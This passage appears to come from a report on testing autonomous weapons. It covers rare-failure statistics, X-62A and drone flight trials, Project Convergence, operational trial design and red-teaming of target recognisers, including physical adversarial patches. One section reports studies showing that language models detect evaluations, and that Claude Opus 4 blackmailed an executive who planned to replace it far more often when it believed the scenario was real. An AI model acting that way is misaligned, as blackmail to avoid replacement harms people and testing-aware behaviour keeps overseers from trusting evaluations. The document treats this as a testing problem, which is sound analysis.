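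Testers can make more progress by checking the steps that lead to a rare failure. Suppose the munition attacks an ambulance only if its recogniser mislabels the vehicle on the first pass and again on a second look from another angle. Testers could fly an unarmed surrogate drone past real ambulances thousands of times. If the first look is wrong 1 time in 50, and the second is wrong 1 time in 20 when the first was wrong, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000. Testers have to measure the second rate in the cases where the first look failed. If they measure it over all passes, they will miss causes that affect both looks, such as mud on the red cross. Mud might make the second look fail half the time after the first has failed, which would raise the combined rate to 1 in 100.

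### Digital twins and access to contractors' models

A digital twin is a virtual version of a physical product, updated as new data about the product arrive. A twin of the munition might incorporate wear on its camera or a new software version, whereas an ordinary simulation stays the same until someone revises it. A twin could help testers keep a simulation up to date, but data from uneventful flights would not show whether the simulation represents ambulances or decoys accurately.

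American weapons programmes appear to have made little use of digital twins in testing. GAO examined the acquisition and test documents of eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter, the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle and the Ford-class aircraft carrier, and found that none of the plans considered using digital twins for repeated testing during development. The eight include no autonomous weapons and are too few to represent all programmes. But GAO chose them partly because officials or documents had identified them as possible users of modern design tools or test methods, so other programmes may well be further behind.

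Testers often can't get the models they need because contractors hold them. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain models and data through the contract, and officials told GAO that this sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not consulted testers while drawing up their acquisition strategies. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, because an independent tester who can't examine the contractor's simulation has to trust the contractor's account of its accuracy.

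Money and rules contribute to the delay. Testers rely on weapons programmes to pay for many of their digital tools, and smaller programmes may have little to spend. The Pentagon's developmental test policy required testers to consider digital twins only for some software programmes. In reply to GAO, the Army and Air Force agreed to revise their policies, while the Navy preferred to wait for new department-wide rules.

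### The X-62A, from simulated dogfights to live flight

Flight tests of the X-62A are the best-documented public case of moving a learned controller from simulation into the air. The X-62A is a surrogate platform, a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The tests were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019.

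In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, teams entered software agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one team's agent. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. The agent switched between several learned policies, each specialised for part of a fight. In practice matches, the teams' agents flew against one another, expert pilots and DARPA's own agents, some of which flew like cruise missiles. In August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

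Simulator errors are especially troublesome in reinforcement learning, because an agent can learn to depend on them. If the simulated aircraft responds to a command a tenth of a second too soon, the agent may learn a manoeuvre that fails in a real aircraft. The X-62A teams therefore tested their software in simulation, then with hardware in the loop, before flying it.

The first flights took place over several days in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew different software, with a safety pilot on board and simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, saving a year or more. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared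 to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. DARPA did not include the size or cause of these differences in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge from it how well the simulator predicted the flights.

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said flying the agents was critical "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The X-62A had a safety trip system, a form of runtime assurance, which helped the team revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

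The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). In 2023 the X-62A also fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

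The dogfights prove, as Kohler says, that this kind of AI can be used safely in flight, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would fail. Even 21 flights with unchanged software and no disconnection would be compatible with a disconnection rate of 13% per flight. The actual evidence is weaker, because the X-62A's software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight and the safety pilots' reported record covers only the dogfights.

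The flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024, and when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft, its agents responded to a simulated threat, according to the 310th Space Wing. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that testers often supply simulated sensor data to study one problem at a time. That is sensible, but it meant the early flights mainly tested flying and tactics, while the example munition's worst errors would probably be in recognising what its sensors detect.

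### Flight tests since the X-62A dogfights

In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet, a step towards real perception. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts across eight flights. An intercept meant reaching a suitable tactical position, without firing a weapon. Lockheed supplied both the agent and the sensor, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. In a parallel series, the test team installed another developer's agent and tested rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

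The Air Force is also testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that it intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours by General Atomics' YFQ-42A, during which an operator sent it mission-level commands. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed autopilot.

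Simulation can miss such a fault if engineers use the same wrong figures in the autopilot and the simulated aircraft, because the two will then agree. It is unclear whether that happened here. Testers can guard against it by measuring the real aircraft's weight and balance and putting those figures into the simulation independently of the autopilot's data.

In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A became the first of these US aircraft to fire a missile, launching an inert AIM-120 at a digital target while a human operator kept the decision to fire (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). General Dale White said the launch let the Air Force check its "digital integration models with actual data". In November the YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to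 fire air-to-air munition*). These launches could test the missile's release and its link with the aircraft, but without a real target they could not show whether the missile would hit a manoeuvring jet.

An Australian trial in December 2025 went further when Boeing's MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 and destroyed a real fighter-class target drone, according to Airforce Technology's *Boeing and RAAF MQ-28 air-to-air autonomous weapon engagement*. But a crewed F/A-18F had identified the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A command aircraft authorised the shot.

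Later American trials had more realistic users, but much of the combat was still simulated. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reported that Air Force operational testers collected data during an exercise in July 2026 while troops serviced YFQ-44As and loaded inert missiles. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* described an October trial in which an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported that both types of drone were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. None of the completed trials tested selecting a target and striking it without further approval, which the example munition has to do.

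### Systems that can recognise a test

Comparing simulated and live results assumes that the system does not behave differently because it is being tested. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can plan and carry out tasks, may not meet this assumption. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92.

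Recognising a test matters for safety if the model then behaves differently. In the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put the model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference. But a tester who saw only the second group would have badly underestimated the risk.

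No public test appears to have shown a comparable effect in a military system. The AlphaDogfight agents were reinforcement-learning controllers, which are very different from language models. An image recogniser like the munition's could also behave differently in a simulation, but more likely because the pictures were unrealistic. The risk would be greater if an army used a language model to plan attacks for a group of munitions. Exercise code names, empty civilian radio channels or suspiciously tidy map coordinates could reveal that a mission was a test. Testers could replay recorded inputs from real missions with the weapons disconnected, and compare the resulting plans with those the model produced in obvious exercises. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the exercise results, even if the model passed every exercise.

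## Operational trials with real units and a free opponent

Testers need live results to check a simulation against, and they learn most from operational trials, in which ordinary soldiers use a system on a realistic mission while other soldiers try to defeat them. A trial can show whether the example munition helps a unit win and whether soldiers can keep it working in heat and dust. But missions are expensive, so a trial includes too few of them to show that wrongful strikes are very rare.

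### The decision and the measures

Planning starts with the decision that the results will inform, such as whether the army should issue the munition to reconnaissance companies for use over desert and farmland, by day and night, against an enemy with jammers. From a question that specific, planners can work out who should operate the munition, where, and against whom. Asking only whether the munition works is too vague to plan around. Planners can also state in advance which results would lead to approval, refusal, or approval for some conditions only.

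The operational test office, which publishes under its initials DOT&E, judges whether weapons are effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). For the munition, testers could treat lethality as part of effectiveness and use measures like these:

| Heading | Question | Possible measures for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the company accomplish its mission? | Share of enemy armoured vehicles destroyed in the time allowed; wrongful strikes per sortie |
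| Suitability | Can soldiers carry it, operate it and keep it working? | Share of launches that reach the search area; minutes from order to launch; weight per soldier |
| Survivability | Do the munition and its crew withstand enemy action? | Munitions lost to gunfire or jamming; launch crews that the enemy finds; abort orders that get through |

Most of these measures concern the mission rather than the machine. The munition might recognise 95% of the tanks it sees and still contribute little if its crew takes 20 minutes to launch it and the column has moved on. Testers also want to know how tired or frustrated the crew becomes. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to find out, so testers have to design the questions as carefully as the flights.

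### Crews, equipment and the opposing force

The munitions in the trial should match the ones the army will buy. A company may build its prototypes by hand and pick the best batteries for them, but a factory making 10,000 copies will not. The software should also stay the same throughout the trial, or testers should report each version's results separately.

The crews should be typical soldiers with as many days of training as later crews will get. The results will be too good if the army picks its best drone pilots, and too poor if it picks soldiers who have barely seen the munition. The company's engineers should stay away from the crews during missions, since no engineer will be there in combat to restart the software.

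An opposing force plays the enemy. It needs a mission of its own, such as getting a supply column through a valley, and commanders who want to win. Before the trial, it should receive the information a real enemy would probably have, along with samples of the army's munitions if the army expects some to be captured. Within safety limits, it may hide, scatter, jam or put out decoys as it likes, and it may change its methods after each mission.

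The opposing force's freedom to adapt makes the results harder to analyse. Suppose a munition hits a target on 80% of sorties in the first half of the trial and 40% in the second, after the opposing force has learned to park under bridges. The average is 60%, but 40% is probably the better guide to how the munition would perform in a long war. Testers should therefore report results in chronological order and log what the opposing force tried.

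Planners can keep some control over a trial by fixing the opposing force's equipment and letting the force decide how to use it. For example, they might give it two jammers on some missions and none on others. Telling it where to put the jammers would produce cleaner data but make the enemy less realistic.

### A run matrix for the example munition

A trial also needs a comparison group, which here means the same soldiers without the autonomous munition. If a company with the munition destroys 60% of the enemy's vehicles, that could be better or worse than it would do with its existing weapons. In this sketch, the company fights each mission twice, once with the autonomous munition and once with an older one that an operator steers.

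| Pair | Terrain | Light | Enemy jammers | Weapon in the first mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Day | No | Autonomous |
| 2 | Desert | Day | Yes | Operator-steered |
| 3 | Desert | Night | No | Operator-steered |
| 4 | Desert | Night | Yes | Autonomous |
| 5 | Farmland | Day | No | Operator-steered |
| 6 | Farmland | Day | Yes | Autonomous |
| 7 | Farmland | Night | No | Autonomous |
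| 8 | Farmland | Night | Yes | Operator-steered |

The order matters because both sides learn the ground during the first mission of a pair. In this matrix, the autonomous munition goes first in half of the pairs under each condition, such as desert, night or jamming, so neither weapon gets most of the benefit. Testers run the eight pairs in random order as far as the weather and the range timetable allow. A second company then repeats them with the order within each pair reversed. The 32 missions would take about nine weeks at one every two days.

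Each mission includes a dozen enemy armoured vehicles and twenty civilian ones, among them tractors, buses and ambulances. People drive these vehicles, so the munition carries no explosive and pulls out of its dive at a safe height. Testers check the last seconds of the attack separately, using live warheads against empty, remote-controlled vehicles.

Suppose chance makes the share of enemy vehicles destroyed differ between the two missions of a pair, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 16 pairs, testers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 15 points. To detect a difference of 5 points as reliably, they would need nearly 130 pairs. A trial with 16 pairs can therefore reveal a large improvement or a large shortfall, but probably not a small one. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not if the opposing force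 keeps learning.

The trial provides much weaker evidence on wrongful strikes. If the company launches six autonomous munitions in each of 16 missions, the trial includes 96 sorties. With no wrongful strikes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 3.1% if the sorties are independent, and about 7.5% if sorties in the same mission have a correlation of 0.3. An army that needs a rate below 1 in 1,000 has to get most of its evidence elsewhere, for example from thousands of unarmed flights over civilian traffic. The trial can still show whether those flights left out something that happens in battle.

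### Ground truth and scoring rules

Ground truth is an independent record of what happened. The munition's own log can't supply it, because a munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will record an attack on a troop carrier. Testers therefore put a recorder on every vehicle to log its position and the time, and they record radio signals to tell jamming from an ordinary fault. The munition also has to save its images, its decisions and every order it receives.

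Small timing errors can spoil this record. If a column of mixed vehicles is moving at 15 metres per second, 50 metres apart, and the munition's clock is two seconds out, the vehicles will appear 30 metres from their true positions. An analyst who matches the strike to the nearest vehicle will then pick the wrong one, and could record a strike on an ambulance as a hit on the tank next to it.

Testers also have to agree before the first mission how to score doubtful events. For the munition, the rules might be:

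| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| It dives at a tank 50 metres outside the search area | Wrongful strike |
| It dives at a wooden decoy | Failed attack, but no wrongful strike |
| It dives at an ambulance and the operator aborts the attack | Wrongful attack that the operator stopped, counted separately |
| It overheats and turns back | Failed sortie |
| A soldier with the full training connects the antenna wrongly | Failed sortie |
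| A safety officer clears the sky for a medical helicopter | No test, so the crew repeats the run |

People with a stake in the result will argue about these cases afterwards. Suppose the munition hits its target on 60 of 96 sorties, a success rate of 62.5%, and overheating caused 12 of the failures. If programme staff persuade the scorers to exclude those 12 sorties because the heat was exceptional, the rate rises to 71%, which would meet a 70% requirement. A scoring panel that includes independent testers should settle disputes without knowing how each ruling affects the total.

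### Demonstrations, exercises and competitions

Armed forces also learn about new equipment from events that look like trials but have other purposes.

| Event | Main purpose | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show that a system can do something | It worked at least once in these conditions | How often it fails, and what happens in other conditions |
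| Exercise | Train troops or try out ideas | Practical problems when real units use it | How common the problems are, and what caused them |
| Purchasing competition | Choose between products | Which entrant scored best on this course | Whether the winner is good enough |
| Operational trial | Decide whether a system is fit for use | Performance against standards set beforehand, with a margin of error | Very rare failures, and enemies unlike the opposing force |

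Experiments and operational tests can overlap. In 2020 Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy said that putting weapons into Project Convergence, the US Army's series of large experiments, was "a much more effective means for operational tests", according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). That year's event revealed faults, including new artillery shells that landed next to the target without exploding. It took place in the Arizona desert, where temperatures reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49°C), and the commander in charge thought that troops who could succeed there could do it "almost anywhere on Earth". Success in the desert may show that tyres and batteries will work elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a machine-learned recognition system will.

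Competitions will matter more for purchasing if Project Agincourt goes as planned. Their great advantage over demonstrations is that the companies do not set the course, but their results still need careful reading.

Luck is one reason the top score in a competitive trial can overstate the winner's performance. Suppose 20 companies enter munitions that all have a true hit rate of 60%, and each company's munition is tested in ten attacks. There is about a 61% chance that at least one will hit nine or ten times. The buyer would then announce a winner with a scored hit rate of 90% or more, although it is no better than the others. The overstatement grows as more companies enter and as each makes fewer attacks. Buyers can correct for this by testing the winners again and using only the new results to estimate their performance.

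The scoring formula can also decide which munition wins. Suppose munition A hits 18 of 20 tanks and 2 of 10 ambulances, while munition B hits 15 tanks and no ambulances. At five points for each tank and a penalty of five for each ambulance, A wins by 80 points to 75. If the penalty is doubled, B wins by 75 to 70. A buyer can avoid choosing a penalty by setting a maximum rate of wrongful strikes and ranking only the entrants that meet it. Ten ambulances are too few to check that limit, so the buyer would need a separate test.

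### Project Convergence at Fort Irwin

The largest Project Convergence event so far took place at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) gives the dates as 20 to 29 July 2026. The Army's own account, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026), puts the number of participants at over 9,700. The event focused mainly on a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control, but soldiers also tried out drones and driverless vehicles. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* counts more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit under evaluation.

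The opponent was realistic by peacetime standards. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which is based at Fort Irwin and specialises in acting as the enemy, played the Chinese army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. An Army colonel told Borgeson that planners had allowed more "free play" than before because strictly controlled experiments did not always reveal whether equipment could withstand combat. A British brigadier said that a trained enemy free to act was more demanding than a scripted simulation.

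Desert conditions caused much of the trouble. *美军沙漠演习暴露AI装备脆弱* (2026), a Chinese article that retells Wall Street Journal reporting, describes overheated servers, batteries that would not charge and soldiers who draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas in temperatures close to 43°C. The heat forced Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, to land when it was supposed to stay in the air. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew one, said a gust of wind could drive it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind steep ridges.

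Anduril acknowledged the overheating. It said it had tested the drone in heat and cold beforehand and was now prioritizing performance in extreme conditions. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Bennett said the drone overheated the longer it hovered in search of a target. Earlier tests could therefore have missed the problem, since a short flight on a hot day might end before the drone overheated. Short flights could miss the same problem in the example munition, which also has to loiter.

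Other drones did better. The Perimeter 8, a water-cooled hybrid-electric model, worked by day and night. Hürriyet Daily News reported that a Shadow reconnaissance drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies. When jamming disturbed the video from some smaller drones, their pilots flew them higher until the picture cleared. This was sensible, but a higher drone is also easier to see and shoot at, and a trial would have measured both effects.

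Soldiers also found problems that laboratory tests would have missed. One scout team tried to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post on the first day, arrived exhausted, and took only two batteries after that. Carrying fewer batteries made the manufacturer's figures for flying time less useful as a guide to how long the team could use the drone. When ridges blocked the signal, the scouts sometimes moved the antenna uphill, even though this could reveal their position.

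These reports show that the failures can happen, which takes only one case, but not how often they happen. Neither the Army nor the press has published the number of launches, overheated drones or lost links, and no one has published a comparison with similar units that had no drones. A lieutenant told DefenseScoop how his platoon, down to one armoured vehicle, used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing itself. His account may well be typical, but it doesn't show what the platoon would have achieved with its ordinary missiles.

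The causes are also disputed. The crew of a Theiss UAV Solutions drone waited for a battery to charge and then took another ten minutes to launch the drone, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder replied that three minutes was normal. He blamed occasional delays on untrained soldiers or another firm's radio parts, and pointed out that the drones were more than three years old. A soldier reported a similar delay with Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1. Teledyne questioned his account and said it had had very little time to train the operators.

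The Army had kept company staff out of the training area so that the soldiers would fight without their help, which was the right choice for realism. But when soldiers have had little training, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the drone's design or the crew's preparation. A trial would deal with this by giving each crew the planned training, recording it, and counting the crew's mistakes against the system, because soldiers in service will make the same ones.

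The exercise provided little evidence about autonomy. *美军沙漠演习暴露AI装备脆弱* reports that soldiers flew the drones without full autonomy or any AI assistance, and for at most half of their maximum flying time. DefenseScoop's account differs somewhat. It says some drones could track a target or return by themselves and one operator could fly three at once, but people identified the targets and decided which to strike. Bennett flew the Bolt-M to less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers had to share the airspace and chose to make more flights over shorter distances, so this does not refute the advertised range.

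At one point, five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the same airspace. Under the scoring rules for the example munition, testers would repeat this run. The incident still matters, because an army at war will also have to keep its helicopters and drones apart.

Army officials answered that the event was meant to let selected units try drones and learn about them, rather than fill the sky with autonomous weapons. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said it was also a way to check suppliers' claims. It could test a claim such as "works in the desert", which a single overheated drone can refute, but testing a claim that a drone completes 90% of its missions requires counting missions.

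The Army may have better evidence than it has released. Its test command focused on the command network, where evaluators matched soldiers' complaints with the equipment's digital logs to find the cause. Other observers collected soldiers' comments on the drones and passed them to senior leaders. In August the test command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the network results. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the network functional but not yet optimised, as quoted in Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*.

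Anduril said its Bolt-M was connected to the new network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that their drones were connected, and some did not know. Connection logs for each drone would show which ones were.

### What test ranges cannot reproduce

Even a well-planned trial is only as realistic as its range. The operational test office's annual report accepts that live tests of every combat situation are "simply not feasible". One of its chapters, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, lists what the ranges lack. Several of the gaps would affect a trial of the example munition:

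- **Space.** American and enemy weapons now reach much further than the available airspace. A munition that can fly 100 kilometres might have to circle over a small area, so the trial would not test its navigation over a long route.
- **Jammers and other emitters.** Ranges need more, and more varied, copies of enemy radars, satellite-navigation jammers and data-link jammers to produce a realistically crowded radio environment. A munition that resists one type of jammer has shown little about its resistance to others.
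- **Targets.** For each enemy air-defence system, ranges should have enough movable replicas with the right shape, reflections, camouflage and decoys. A recogniser tested on crude replicas may do much better or worse against real vehicles.
- **Uncrewed opponents.** Testers need surrogate drones that they can update continuously, and safe places to fly many of them, with radio frequencies set aside for the purpose.
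- **Instrumentation.** The systems that combine live aircraft and ground forces with simulated weapons do not yet include enough autonomous systems or their real-time data.

The last gap matters because troops in a trial don't fire live weapons at each other. Instead, software calculates who would have died and signals the "dead" to stop. If it doesn't receive the munition's position in time, an enemy vehicle may fight on for ten minutes after the munition has hit it, which changes the course of the whole mission.

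DOT&E also wants mobile equipment to record every radio signal in a test. Without those recordings, analysts may be unable to tell whether a link was lost because of the enemy's jammer, a friendly radio or a hill. Testers need permission for powerful jamming because it can interfere with civilian radio and navigation. They may have to limit its strength, direction or hours, and should report those limits with the results.

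The office is asking for money, which gives it a reason to emphasise shortages, and the chapter does not measure them. Fort Irwin shows that extensive jamming and a capable opponent are possible at least some of the time. Still, most of the gaps make a trial easier for the munition than combat would be, with fewer jammers, shorter routes and poorer decoys, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success. The office recommends a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems to fill some of the gaps, but its simulations would also need checking against live data.

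### Why shared data standards matter

No single trial will be large enough, so testers want to combine results from several. DOT&E plans to draw on contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use by troops as well as its own trials. For the munition, this could raise the number of sorties from 96 to several thousand. But the results can be combined only if all the testers counted the same things.

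Two ranges testing the same counter-drone weapon could define a "defeat" differently, with one recording it when the attacking drone loses its radio link and the other when the drone hits the ground. The two definitions may give similar results for a drone that a person steers, but an autonomous drone can lose its link and still reach its target. Against autonomous drones, a jammer might therefore score 90% on the first range and 20% on the second without any change in its performance. An official who relied on the 90% for one of the quick approvals in Hegseth's September memo could send troops a jammer that does not protect them.

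A common standard would define each event, such as a launch, a detection, an attack and a defeat, and specify which attempts count toward the total. It would also set the units of measurement, the clock and the accuracy of position records, and require testers to record the software version, weather, crew training and enemy tactics with each result. DOT&E asks for consistent records of time and position "regardless of range, platform, or weapon", which would cover part of such a standard. Testers should also keep the raw logs, so that if a later team finds that an old definition hid a dangerous kind of failure, it can rescore the old sorties instead of flying them again.

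Trials that follow the same standard perfectly can still produce different results because their conditions differ. Heat, for example, could make results from Fort Irwin in July differ from those from a cool coastal range. Common definitions would at least let analysts see that temperature was the difference, so they could avoid averaging the two results into a figure that is accurate for neither place.

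## Red-teaming: searching for failures as an opponent would

The opposing force in an operational trial has only a few weeks to learn how the munition behaves, and has to fight a battle at the same time. A real enemy may have years to study captured munitions in a laboratory. Red-teaming partly closes this gap by having specialists act as the enemy and search for the conditions in which a system fails worst. Testers can't try every situation, and thinking like an attacker is one good way to choose which ones to try.

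### What a successful or failed attack proves

Random sampling estimates an average failure rate, while a red team looks for the worst situation an enemy could create. The farm truck with pipes and a tarpaulin barely affects the munition's average failure rate, but a red team that found it would put it at the top of its report.

A single failure is enough to prove a weakness if the attack caused it. Suppose the munition's recogniser mislabels 1 vehicle in 100 without any attack, and a red team tries 200 paint patterns once each. About two patterns will seem to work even if none has any effect. So the team has to repeat each promising attack on fresh runs and compare it with a control, such as the same vehicle in plain paint.

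A campaign that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the munition may be sound or the team may have been weak, rushed or unlucky. Let π be the probability, before the campaign, that a serious weakness exists, and d the chance that this team would find it with the time and access it had. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π]

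If π is 80% and d is 10%, a campaign that finds no serious weaknesses lowers the probability only to 78%. With d at 50% it falls to 67%, and with d at 90% to 29%. If a report includes the finding "the red team found no serious weaknesses" but doesn't describe the effort, readers cannot tell which of these figures applies.

Testers can estimate d by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. If it finds 10 of 20, d is about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. The estimate holds only for weaknesses like the planted ones, and people tend to plant faults they already know about.

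A second method uses two teams that work separately. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

### Planning a campaign

Planning starts with a threat model, a description of the opponent the team will imitate. It sets out what the opponent knows, what they can touch, and how much time and money they have. An army might want three campaigns for the example munition:

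| Opponent | Knowledge | Access | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry unit under attack | Has watched the munition fly | None | A week and local materials |
| National laboratory | Has public documents and captured munitions | Can open and test the munitions | A year and specialist equipment |
| Hostile supplier | Knows part of the design | Can alter data or software before delivery | Several years |

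Testers often give the red team more information than the enemy would have, such as the source code, to make up for the team having less time. This makes a failed attack more informative but a successful one easier to dispute, so the team should check whether a successful attack still works without the extra information.

The rules of engagement list what the team may do, who can stop it and which systems it must leave alone. Some limits are unavoidable, such as those that keep a navigation test from misleading a passing airliner. But the results should state every limit, because if the team could not touch the operator's control station, for example, the campaign provides no evidence about that station.

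Like other testers, the red team needs to be independent of the programme and the vendor, but it also needs the engineers' help to understand the system. It should include people with different skills, such as a machine-learning researcher who knows how a recogniser uses texture and an infantry sergeant who knows where soldiers would hide a vehicle.

Planners also need to set a stopping rule in advance. A team that stops at its first success will report one weakness when there may be ten. A better rule might be to work for at least 60 days, then continue until three weeks pass without a new kind of failure. The team should log how many people and how much time each successful attack took, because an attack that two people devised in an afternoon is more worrying than one that took ten people a year.

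Next comes severity. These invented findings show how testers might sort them:

| Finding | Worst consequence | What the enemy needs | Successful repeats | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern on farm trucks attracts attacks | Civilian deaths | Local materials | 18 of 20 | No use near civilian traffic until repaired |
| False navigation signals move the search area | Attacks outside the boundary | Specialist transmitter | 7 of 10 | Add an independent position check before fielding |
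| A corrupt maintenance file stops the launcher | A 20-minute delay | Access to an army laptop | 10 of 10 | Repair in the next update |

Many organisations score a risk's harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. That would give a very unlikely attack that kills civilians (5 × 1) the same score as a very likely one that causes a brief delay (1 × 5). To avoid this, a rule could bar use of the system in any conditions where a practical attack would lead to wrongful strikes.

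Finally, engineers repair the weaknesses and the team attacks again. The team needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because engineers can train a recogniser to resist only the old patterns. The team can also withhold some of the successful patterns from the engineers and use them to test the repair. If the repaired recogniser resists 95% of the patterns the engineers saw but only 40% of the withheld ones, the underlying weakness remains. Testers also need to rerun ordinary cases, since a recogniser that now rejects more odd-looking vehicles may miss real tanks.

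### Deceiving the sensors

Paul Scharre describes a well-known military example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working on a DARPA project spent six days improving a system that detected people, while a squad of Marines walked around in front of it. The next day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to reach the system from about 300 metres away without being detected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted the whole way, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

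The Marines knew little about machine learning, but they guessed that the detector had learned what people look like when they walk. The story is limited evidence because some Marines moved in pairs, which left fewer than eight independent trials, and because it includes no retest of an improved detector. Still, it shows that people without technical skill could defeat this detector outdoors, which six days of cooperative testing had not revealed.

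Academic attacks more often begin on a computer, where researchers can alter an image pixel by pixel. In the field, the same pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) criticizes most academic work for ignoring these changes and attacking a model in isolation rather than the whole system.

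For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they targeted misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues showed the same kind of sign to two standard object detectors, which still found it. The original classifier had received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene.

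Eykholt and colleagues soon overcame that defence in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), using new patterns designed against a detector called YOLOv2. Indoors, the detector missed the sign in over 85% of frames. The attack was weaker outdoors but still worked most of the time. The detector missed the sign in 72.5% of frames when a poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when the sign carried stickers.

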